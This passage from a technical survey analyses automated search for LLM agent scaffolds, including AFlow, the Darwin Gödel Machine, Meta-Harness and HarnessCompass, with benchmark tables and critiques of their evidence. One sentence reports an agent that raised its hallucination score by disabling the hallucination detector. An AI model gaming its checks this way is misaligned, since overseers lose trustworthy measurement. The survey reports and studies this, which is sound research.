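Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini as the solver for their main comparison. They also reran Meta Agent Search with the same two models for 30 rounds. HotpotQA and DROP are scored by F1, and the other columns give the percentage solved.

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
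| Plain call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| Meta Agent Search, rerun | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

The paper reports relative improvements of 5.7% over manual methods and 19.5% over earlier automated ones. Its method's average score of 80.3 is 4.3 points above the 76.0 of self-consistency, the manual method with the best average, and 13.1 points above the 67.2 of Meta Agent Search.

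AFlow's gain over manual methods is largest on MBPP, at 9.8 points. Its workflow there generates three solutions, picks one, runs it against that first test case and prompts for a fix if it fails. The manual methods in the table had no such test to run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow beat the best manual method by only 0.7 points, though there was little room for improvement above 93%.

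Some of the improvement came from matching the answer format to the scoring method. On HotpotQA, the best workflow ends with a call that strips the answer down to a bare name or phrase, which raises its overlap with a short reference answer. On MATH, the proposer used the logs to add an instruction in round 2 to put answers in a particular LaTeX box. A workflow in round 8 that lacked both this instruction and the Programmer operator scored 43.4%, below the blank workflow. Fixing the format is legitimate elicitation, but it can raise the score without improving the reasoning.

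The scaffold that Meta Agent Search found did worse on average than no scaffold at all. This is surprising because the archive in the original design starts with hand-designed agents, including self-consistency, which beat the plain call here by an average of 3.2 points. A search that just returned its best starting agent should have done better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the crowded archive, and they criticise the HotpotQA agent for adding experts and summaries when the question needed smaller steps.

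However, a rerun by the makers of a competing method is weak evidence. On DROP, Hu's group reported 79.4 with the older GPT-3.5, while the rerun scored 76.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The two groups used different samples of questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but one would expect the newer model to score higher.

AFlow's workflows were also fairly cheap to run. On the HumanEval test set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini cost about 2 cents with plain calls, 5 cents with AFlow's workflow and 18 cents with self-consistency. AFlow scored three points higher than self-consistency, so its lead on this test did not come from making more calls. These figures exclude the cost of the search.

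The operators mattered less than one might expect. AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K without them, and the proposer built its own version of an ensemble from basic model calls. The proposer's instructions mention ensembles by name, along with reviewing and revising, so it may not have come up with the idea unaided.

These searches rely on a numerical score. For tasks that have none, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark each result out of 20 and compared its marks with those of three human annotators. In a search for a workflow that writes research ideas, the model and the annotators agreed on which of eight rounds were best and worst. But the model's averages ranged only from 17.6 to 19.7, while the annotators' ranged from 9.7 to 19.1, so such a judge can guide a search correctly and still measure its improvement poorly.

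### Moving a scaffold to other models and tasks

To save money, an evaluator might search with a cheap solver and then transfer the result to an expensive one. Hu and colleagues tried this on ARC by taking the three agents that had done best with GPT-3.5 and running them with other solvers. Self-Refine, in the top row, is a hand-designed agent that criticises and corrects its own answer. The figures are percent correct.

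| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Top agent with GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Runner-up | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Third place | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The third-placed agent consistently beat the hand-designed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that this is true of the discovered agents in general, but the top agent fell slightly below Self-Refine on both Claude models, and the order of the three reversed on every new solver. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top agent scored 38.7%, while another agent already in the archive scored 48.3%. An evaluator who had carried over only the top agent would have missed the better one. Testing several finalists on the new model would have avoided this and takes little compute compared with a search.

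The paper's explanation is that the third agent uses simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, which suits stronger models. The top agent's scrambled feedback may be another reason, since a model that can make good use of criticism loses more when the criticism arrives as disconnected words.

Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect on HumanEval. With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, a workflow that AFlow found using that same model scored 94.7%, and one that it found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, a difference of about five problems. Both beat a plain call to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 87.0%. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as solvers, the two workflows scored within a point of each other and slightly better than the best manual method.

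How well an agent transfers between kinds of task depends on how similar the tasks are. Hu and colleagues took the best agents from their seeded search on MGSM and tested them on other tasks. On GSM8K, the top agent scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The two benchmarks are closely related, since MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. On a harder variant of GSM8K, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. On two easier sets of word problems, the lead shrank to between two and four points.

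Outside mathematics the results were mixed. The best of the three agents scored 71.9 on DROP, about six points above the hand-designed agents but well below the 79.4 from a search on DROP itself. On MMLU, one agent was a point better than the best hand-designed agent and the other two were worse. On GPQA, all three were worse. A search on one subject can give a useful starting point for another, but the resulting agents' scores are weak evidence of the best the solver could do there.

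### Workflow search since 2024

These results are now dated, since the models that solved the tasks were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were also mostly single questions with short answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test tasks with many steps in a complex environment. Dangerous capabilities would mostly show up in tasks of that kind.

Later methods changed each part of this approach. With A2Flow (2025), people no longer need to write the operators. According to *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, it extracts operators from demonstrations, groups similar ones into reusable patterns and refines them before the search. *FlowScout* (2026) generates workflows for tool-using agents in a particular domain and improves them with feedback from running them. *BayesFlow* (2026) samples a varied set of good workflows instead of searching for a single best one,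 which would have been useful in the ARC transfer experiment.

Another group of methods trains the proposer. ScoreFlow fine-tunes it on comparisons between better and worse workflows, which stores what it learns in its weights instead of an archive. *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (2026) describes FlowReasoner, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that designs a separate system for every query.

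*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also designs a workflow for each query, but without training. It first lays out the subtasks, then searches for code to carry out those that seem to need it, and can revise the layout if the code performs badly. In terms of J, a program that designs a new workflow for each task is itself one large scaffold, so the model calls it uses for design count toward the run-time budget. AFlow, in contrast, does its search once, in advance.

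*Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that optimised workflows end up with a small number of layouts in each domain, so a new search for each task may be unnecessary. Its method, SWIFT, extracts general lessons from earlier searches and gives them to a model along with workflows from other tasks. The model then writes a workflow for the new task in one pass. SWIFT outperformed the leading search method on five benchmarks, at about a thousandth of the additional cost per task. The benefit came mostly from the structure of the examples, since replacing every operator's name with a random string preserved over 93% of the average performance.

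This convergence could easily arise because the searches keep returning to the same well-known designs, even if better ones exist. The proposers learned from much the same research literature, and the prompts push them back towards it. AFlow's prompt includes a recommendation to use ensembles and revision, and the one for Meta Agent Search includes an instruction to take inspiration from academic papers. The mathematics search that began with an empty archive beat the seeded one by 14 points, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

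## Coding agents that rewrite scaffolds, including their own

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the proposer is a model that answers prompts, and a fixed program controls what it reads and stores what it writes. By 2025, coding agents could do more of this work themselves. A coding agent can open a scaffold's files, read the logs of its failures, change the code and run it again. Because a coding agent is a model inside a scaffold, it can also rewrite its own scaffold this way.

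Improvements might compound when an agent edits its own scaffold, because an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing that scaffold. A short search would then greatly understate how strong a configuration a longer search could reach.

### From proofs to test scores

Self-improving programs are much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that wrote and tested new versions of its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules.

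In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, proposed a design that needs no human judge. His Gödel machine is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and the goal it should maximise. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for proofs about itself. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the average amount of whatever it should maximise. It must also prove that switching now is better than continuing to look for another rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, within the limits of what its axioms allow it to prove.

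Nobody can prove such things about an agent that runs on a language model. A tool for running tests sounds like an obvious benefit to a coding agent, for example, but a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system changes an agent, runs the new version on a benchmark and records the score. (The group includes all three creators of Meta Agent Search.)

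Without the proof there is no guarantee either. A benchmark score is noisy and measures only rewrites that have been tried. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may get stuck at a local optimum, and they keep an archive of earlier agents to make this less likely.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The archive starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. It has one tool for running shell commands and another that can only show or overwrite an entire file. The search then runs for 80 iterations and produces one new agent in each.

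An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. If agent i solves a share α_i of its benchmark tasks and already has n_i working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. The first factor in the weight favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. The other two have no children and solve 40% and 20%, which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.05. Their chances of selection are 24%, 65% and 11%, so the search would usually branch from the second-best agent. Every agent that has not solved all its tasks has some chance of being selected.

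Next, OpenAI's model o1 receives the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, including the parent's answer, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, written like a GitHub issue, which programmers use to report bugs and request features. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, and this modified copy is the child.

Giving o1 the hidden tests is risky because it could pass the answers on to the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

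The child agent then attempts benchmark tasks in stages, because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, it starts with 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the stages are 10 and 50 tasks.

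A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this condition. A child doesn't have to outperform its parent, so the search can keep a weak design that later turns out to be useful.

An agent can change its own prompts, tools and workflow, but it can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The diagnosis by o1 also happens outside the agent's code, and the models' weights stay frozen. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edits the agents and solves the tasks. On Polyglot, Claude edits the agents and o3-mini solves the tasks, so the proposer and the solver share a scaffold but use different models.

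### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked but below closed-source ones.

On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent's score hardly changed, but the best agent's fell by seven points, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on only 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result has no similar check. Its larger test set leaves less room for luck, but some of the 30-point gain is probably due to the same selection effect.

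Many of the changes repaired weaknesses in the simple starting agent. For instance, the system changed the editing tool so that it could show selected lines and replace a single passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search, scored 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the final one. It did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold, so that scaffold was probably limiting both models.

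Other changes used more computation. The final workflow makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one. The better agents cost more to run, and a test with equal budgets would show how much of the gain repeated attempts alone could have produced.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also disabled parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

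| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

Removing the archive reduced the gain the most. Without it, a bad edit weakens the agent that has to make the next edit, and the search can't return to an earlier version. Always editing the best agent avoids this and recovers more than half of the lost gain on both benchmarks. The rest appears to come from branching off lower-scoring agents.

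Without self-modification, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. This version works much like Meta Agent Search, with a fixed proposer that writes agents for other tasks. Self-modification therefore added at most 11 points, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each run without it cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run of the full system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report run-to-run variation only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary as little, the gaps of eight and ten points on Polyglot are larger than chance would explain.

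The discovered scaffolds transferred unevenly. The scaffold found by searching on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% from a search on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot scaffold scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, it had raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points, but it raised the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. The paper counts these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but they fit better with the explanation that the scaffold mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

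An agent can also raise its test score without getting better at what the test measures. In a side experiment on hallucination, one agent improved its score by disabling the hallucination detection instead of hallucinating less.

### Relatives of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, appeared at about the same time. It is also a single agent that solves coding problems and edits its own code, but it builds on its best version so far instead of branching widely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues meant their "always edit the best agent" version to imitate it. The original agent had its own starting code and tests, so their result is evidence only about the selection rule.

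The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, but a strong agent may produce poor children. The SWE-bench run shows why scoring by descendants might help. On the path to the final agent, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but later descendants more than made up for the drops. A selection rule based only on an agent's own score would undervalue such ancestors. However, a new agent has no descendants, so the search must test its children before it can judge the agent well.

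Hyperagents make the improvement procedure itself editable, so the search can change how it produces new agents.

Live-SWE-agent starts with only a shell and writes new tools while it works on a task, according to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026). It has no separate search, so the work of finding a better scaffold counts toward each task's run-time budget, as it does for methods that design a workflow for every query.

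Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, object that the branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine can't share discoveries. If one branch produces a good editing tool and another a good way to check answers, neither gets the other's improvement. The paper's method selects two parent agents at a time. It collects each parent's code changes and one of its failed tasks, with the log and result, and gives all of this to both parents when they write their child agents.

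The method ranks potential parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty. It represents each agent as a list of the tasks it solved and measures novelty as the average distance from that list to the four most similar ones. An agent that solves unusual tasks can therefore outrank one that solves somewhat more tasks. For example, an agent that scores 40% ranks above one that scores 60% if its novelty is more than 2.25 times as large.

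The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine when the group method's developers reran it. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The comparisons are reasonable because both methods produced the same number of agents and used the same models at the same stages, but the baseline results again come from the developers of a competing method.

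The reported rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench is much less informative. Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run, so the increase reflects both a better scaffold and a better model. Their comparison with human-designed agents also mixes differences in scaffold and model, since the best of those agents on SWE-bench, which scored 71.8%, ran on GPT-5.

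### Meta-Harness and the full record of past attempts

Most of these methods give the proposer only a small sample of past experience. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives o1 one failed task at a time, and Meta Agent Search provides only code and scores. Lee and colleagues suspected that this seriously limited the methods. A decision about what to store in memory may cause a failure many steps later, and neither a score nor a short summary will show the connection.

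Meta-Harness looks for the scaffold that maximises the solver's expected score. If prompt length also matters, it keeps every scaffold that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and length. The proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, works in a folder that holds the code, scores and complete execution records of all earlier candidates. It searches the folder with ordinary commands, decides what went wrong and writes new scaffolds, each as a single Python file. A program checks that they run, tests them on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder. Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing parents, so the proposer can build on any earlier candidate or start again.

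A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods gave their proposers between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. Ten million tokens is far too much for one prompt, so the proposer has to choose what to read. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per iteration.

Lee and colleagues tested how much these records help on three text classification datasets, with GPT-OSS-120B as the solver. They gave several search methods the same proposer and number of evaluations. The table shows the scaffolds' percentage accuracy on the search tasks.

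| Method | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no search | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Meta-Harness with code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness with added summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness with full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With full records, even the median candidate beat the best candidate from every other method. Summaries written by a model did not make up for missing records. The attempts in the top row, each made without knowledge of the others, found a better scaffold than two of the three rival search methods and both restricted versions of Meta-Harness. For this task, learning from earlier candidates hardly helped until the proposer could see what had happened during the runs.

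The methods had the same number of evaluations, but Meta-Harness used more computation because its proposer read far more material before each proposal. An evaluator who pays mainly for test runs would still prefer Meta-Harness, but might not if the proposer's tokens were the main expense.

On separate test questions, the selected scaffold scored 48.6%. The best hand-designed method, ACE, which builds up written lessons from experience, scored 40.9% and used more than four times as much additional context. Much of the lead came from LawBench, where the selected scaffold scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. On a chemistry dataset, the selected scaffold was two points worse. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1% against 70.2% for ACE, so part of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

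Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment tests transfer between models. They describe its five solvers as held-out, although they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the scaffold. Including that model didn't inflate the average gain of 4.7 points, which would be about 5.1 without it.

The gains on TerminalBench-2 were smaller. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-written scaffold that scored 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the score to 76.4%. That gain of about one and a half tasks is weak evidence of a better scaffold, especially since the search used the same tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%.

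The log of this search does show how a proposer can use the records. Its first two candidates combined a code fix with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than the starting scaffold. The proposer identified the rewritten prompt, which both shared, as the likely cause and tested the code fixes without it. After more failures, it added a new step without changing the existing ones, which produced the best candidate of the run. A proposer given only scores would have had little reason to test the fixes separately from the prompt.

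All these scores are for single attempts, and Kim and colleagues have since examined what happens to Meta-Harness's gains when the solver gets many.

### Restricting what the proposer can change

A proposer with this much freedom may write rules that help only on the search tasks. It may also change several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Later methods therefore restrict the proposer.

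*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, settings for sub-agents, and middleware (code that runs between the model's calls). A debugging agent reads the execution records and reports the causes of each failure to an editing agent, which can also read the records itself. The editing agent must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that failed. The editing agent can't alter the scoring program, switch to another model or increase the reasoning budget.

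With GPT-5.4 in every role, ten rounds of scaffold edits raised the Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The starting scaffold had only a shell, but its score was already close to the 71.9% that OpenAI's Codex reached with the same model. The editing agent predicted fairly well what its edits would fix, but it failed to foresee what they would break.

Lin, Liu and colleagues then tested the original scaffold with individual parts of the final one added separately. The new tools, middleware and memory each raised the score, while the new system prompt lowered it. The parts also interfered with one another. On the 30 hardest tasks, the original scaffold with only the new memory scored above Codex's 56.7%, while the complete final scaffold scored 53.3%. The gap may be only a task or so, but it suggests that the search had already produced the parts for a better scaffold for hard tasks.

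Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold contains general engineering knowledge rather than tuning for one benchmark. Their evidence is mixed. The scaffold improved the scores of three models from other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks that the search had used. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the scaffold raised the score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more issues out of 500, and used 12% fewer tokens.

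Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Harness Compass*. Their system, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or file, or that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar codebase. After a failed task, it asks the solver where the scaffold got in the way, once before the solver learns the result and once after. It keeps only the complaints that the execution record supports. In each round, the system develops two scaffolds in parallel, one with changes only to executable parts, such as tools, and the other with changes only to written guidance. It then takes the better scaffold and adds compatible edits from the other.

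Zhang, Zhou and colleagues searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for the final measurement. They also reran Agentic Harness Engineering under the same conditions, with GPT-5.4 and no extended reasoning. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, shell only | 54.0 | 51.6 | 0 |
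| Agentic Harness Engineering, rerun | 63.0 | 54.7 | 20 |
| HarnessCompass, ban on task-specific edits only | 62.0 | 58.4 | 2 |
| The same, with feedback from the solver | 66.0 | 55.8 | 12 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0 | 60.4 | 5 |

In a competitor's rerun, Agentic Harness Engineering gained 9.0 points on the search tasks but only 3.1 on the held-out ones. A competitor may not be a neutral source, but the weak transfer is consistent with the tiny SWE-bench gain that Lin, Liu and colleagues reported themselves. In HarnessCompass, the ban on task-specific edits accounted for 6.8 of the 8.8 points gained on held-out tasks. Adding the solver's feedback raised the search score but lowered the held-out score, a sign of overfitting.

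The finished scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks, although the search had used only GPT-5.4.

*Self-Harness* has the solver propose changes to the scaffold it runs in. The system groups failed runs by what the benchmark rejected and what the agent did to cause it. It gives these patterns to the solver, which suggests several small edits to a fixed list of settings. The system tests each edit on two sets of tasks and accepts it only if

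$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{ho}})>0.$$

Δ_in is the change in the number of successes on the tasks whose failures the solver saw, and Δ_ho is the change on tasks it did not see. An edit must therefore help on one set without hurting the other.

The edits differed by model. MiniMax M2.5 often finished without producing the required file, so its new scaffold includes an instruction to create a first version early and a prompt to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's scaffold gained a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged, and GLM-5's gained instructions for making installed tools available in later shell sessions.

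Scores rose on both sets for all three models on all three benchmarks. The paper calls the unseen tasks "held-out", but they are validation tasks, because scores on them help determine which edits are kept. The acceptance rule also makes improvement on both sets likely, because it rejects edits that lower either score. Some gains are too small to mean much. GLM-5 went from 48.5% to 50.0% on the unseen SWE-bench tasks, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. Others are far too large for luck alone, such as Qwen's rise from 20.0% to 44.4% on the unseen AppWorld tasks.

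Each of these three methods used a single model as both proposer and solver, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain their gains. By contrast, Meta-Harness usually pairs a strong proposer with a weaker solver, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on o1 for its diagnoses.

### Revising a scaffold and benefiting from one

To improve itself, a model must both write good revisions and make use of them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Agentic Harness Engineering) measured these two abilities separately. To measure how well models write revisions, they had seven models revise scaffolds for the same three solvers and averaged the gains. To measure how much models benefit from revisions, they gave six solvers revisions from the same three proposers and took each solver's largest gain.

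All seven proposers did about equally well. On one task, the small Qwen3.5-9B wrote a skill with the same sequence of steps as the one Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, and both skills let Opus solve a task it had failed without them.

The solvers differed much more in their gains. The table gives each solver's gain in points, with its original success rate in percent in parentheses. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools, and SkillsBench tests the use of skills in many fields.

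| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6) | +1.0 (from 3.6) | +5.8 (from 0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7) | +4.3 (from 25.0) | +1.1 (from 4.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2) | +7.0 (from 28.0) | +7.0 (from 0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0) | +3.6 (from 42.4) | +15.1 (from 5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2) | +3.2 (from 54.0) | +3.5 (from 24.4) |
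| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2) | +3.6 (from 61.0) | +5.8 (from 25.6) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that moderately capable models benefit most. This fits the results on the first two benchmarks well, but it fits SkillsBench less well, because Qwen3-235B gained the least there and the weakest model gained as much as the strongest.

A model that writes good revisions does not reliably benefit from revisions. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B wrote the best revisions and also gained the most from revisions. On MCP-Atlas, it wrote the worst revisions but had the second-largest gain. Opus wrote revisions about as useful as any other model's but gained little on either benchmark.

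Lin and colleagues suggest that the strong models have little room to improve because they already solve many of the tasks. This is plausible on SWE-bench but less so on SkillsBench, where Opus failed about three quarters of the tasks and still gained only 5.8 points. Fixing the remaining failures there may require something that a written skill can't supply.

Among the weak models, Qwen3-32B rarely loaded the skills, and when it did, it followed them in only 14% of runs, against 76% for Opus. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of runs. Weak models also followed the instructions less closely as the task went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

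Some of this is a fault of the scaffold. In one case, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger action. The environment accepts such requests only on their own, so the skill never loaded. A few lines of control code could fix that, but Lin and colleagues did not allow edits to that code. Qwen3-32B's small gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a less restricted search could improve its performance.

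Xu's experiment gives the proposer almost complete freedom. One model solves tasks in a scaffold that starts at 49 lines, then reads the records of its attempts and rewrites the scaffold while running in it, so improving the solver also changes how the proposer works. Each of the five rounds uses 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. The limit on added lines shrinks from 500 to 100 to discourage rules for individual tasks.

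On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, the scaffolds written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.3 and 5.0 points. They scored about the same as Claude Code and Codex running the same models. Three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol finished within a point of one another. On five new benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold gained an average of 12.5 points, but nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

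The weaker models did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's final scaffold scored below the original 49 lines. This looks inconsistent with the finding that all proposers are about equally good. One likely reason for the difference is that a solver can ignore a useless skill, but a mistake in the control code affects every task. Xu's system also accepts any new version that passes a few engineering checks, even if its score has dropped. *Self-Harness* tests every edit before accepting it, and a fairly weak model using it roughly doubled its own score on all three benchmarks.

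Xu's results don't show whether Luna wrote a bad scaffold or was unable to use a reasonable one, because each model used only its own revisions. Running each model in the scaffolds that the others wrote would distinguish between these explanations.

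## Whether a search that stops improving has found the best design

AFlow's search on hard MATH problems reached its best score in round 5 and did not beat it in the next 14 rounds. The log does not show why. There may be no workflow in the search space that does better than 55.1% on those problems, the search may have needed, say, 30 more rounds or a different proposer, or it may have written a better workflow and failed to recognise it.

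### Plateaus, local optima and global optima

A plateau is a stretch of a search in which the best recorded score does not rise. A reader can identify a plateau from the search log but cannot directly confirm from it that the search has reached a global optimum, which is a scaffold that achieves J*(M), the highest expected score of any scaffold in the search space.

A scaffold H is a local optimum if one step of the search can't improve on it. In symbols,

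$$J(M,H) \ge J(M,H') \quad \text{for every } H' \in N(H),$$

where N(H) is the set of scaffolds that the search can reach from H with one edit. Suppose a coding scaffold lacks both a tool for running tests and an instruction to test the code. Adding only the tool clutters the prompt and costs a point. Adding only the instruction sends the solver looking for a tool that doesn't exist, which also costs a point. Adding both gains ten points. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find this combination. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive for this reason.

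When a language model proposes the edits, N(H) has no sharp boundary, because the model could in principle write any program in one step. Only a global optimum would then meet the strict definition. In practice, a search is stuck when its proposer is very unlikely to write anything better than the current scaffold, so whether it is stuck depends on the proposer and its instructions as well as the scaffold.

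*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) points out that self-improving systems typically stop after a fixed number of iterations or when the budget runs out, whether or not more search would help. AFlow can also stop at a plateau, when its top three workflows have stayed the same for five rounds. But if each round has a 10% chance of producing a workflow that enters the top three, there is a 59% chance that five rounds in a row will produce none.

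### What AFlow's convergence argument guarantees

Zhang and colleagues argue in an appendix that AFlow will eventually find the best workflow. They start from the premise that code can express every valid arrangement of model calls, so the search space must contain the best one. Convergence then requires that scores are bounded, that the proposer writes valid workflows, and that the probability of improvement is not zero.

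Success rates meet the first condition because they can't exceed 100%. AFlow also keeps its best workflow, so its best score never falls and, given this upper limit, must converge. The second condition fails whenever a workflow's code does not run, but this only slows the search.

The third condition is the doubtful one. A probability can be above zero in every round and still be too small to guarantee success. Suppose the chance of finding the best workflow is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The probability that the search never finds it, even in an infinite number of rounds, is

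$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}.$$

A guarantee requires the chance of improvement to stay above some fixed minimum. A search stuck at a local optimum has zero or almost zero chance of improvement, so the argument assumes that the search doesn't get stuck, which is what it should prove.

AFlow can return to the blank workflow, which always remains eligible as a parent. With four eligible workflows and a λ of 0.2, the blank workflow has at least a 5% chance of being selected in each round. But the proposer then makes only one change. If the best workflow is six changes away from the blank one, the search also has to select the right intermediate workflows over several rounds, and the chance of all this may be tiny. The guarantee holds for any fixed minimum probability, even one in a billion, so it gives no information about whether a search of 20 rounds will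 find the best workflow.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose each proposal has the same probability p of being the best design, regardless of what came before. One proposal misses with probability 1 − p, and n proposals all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding the design at least once, a search needs

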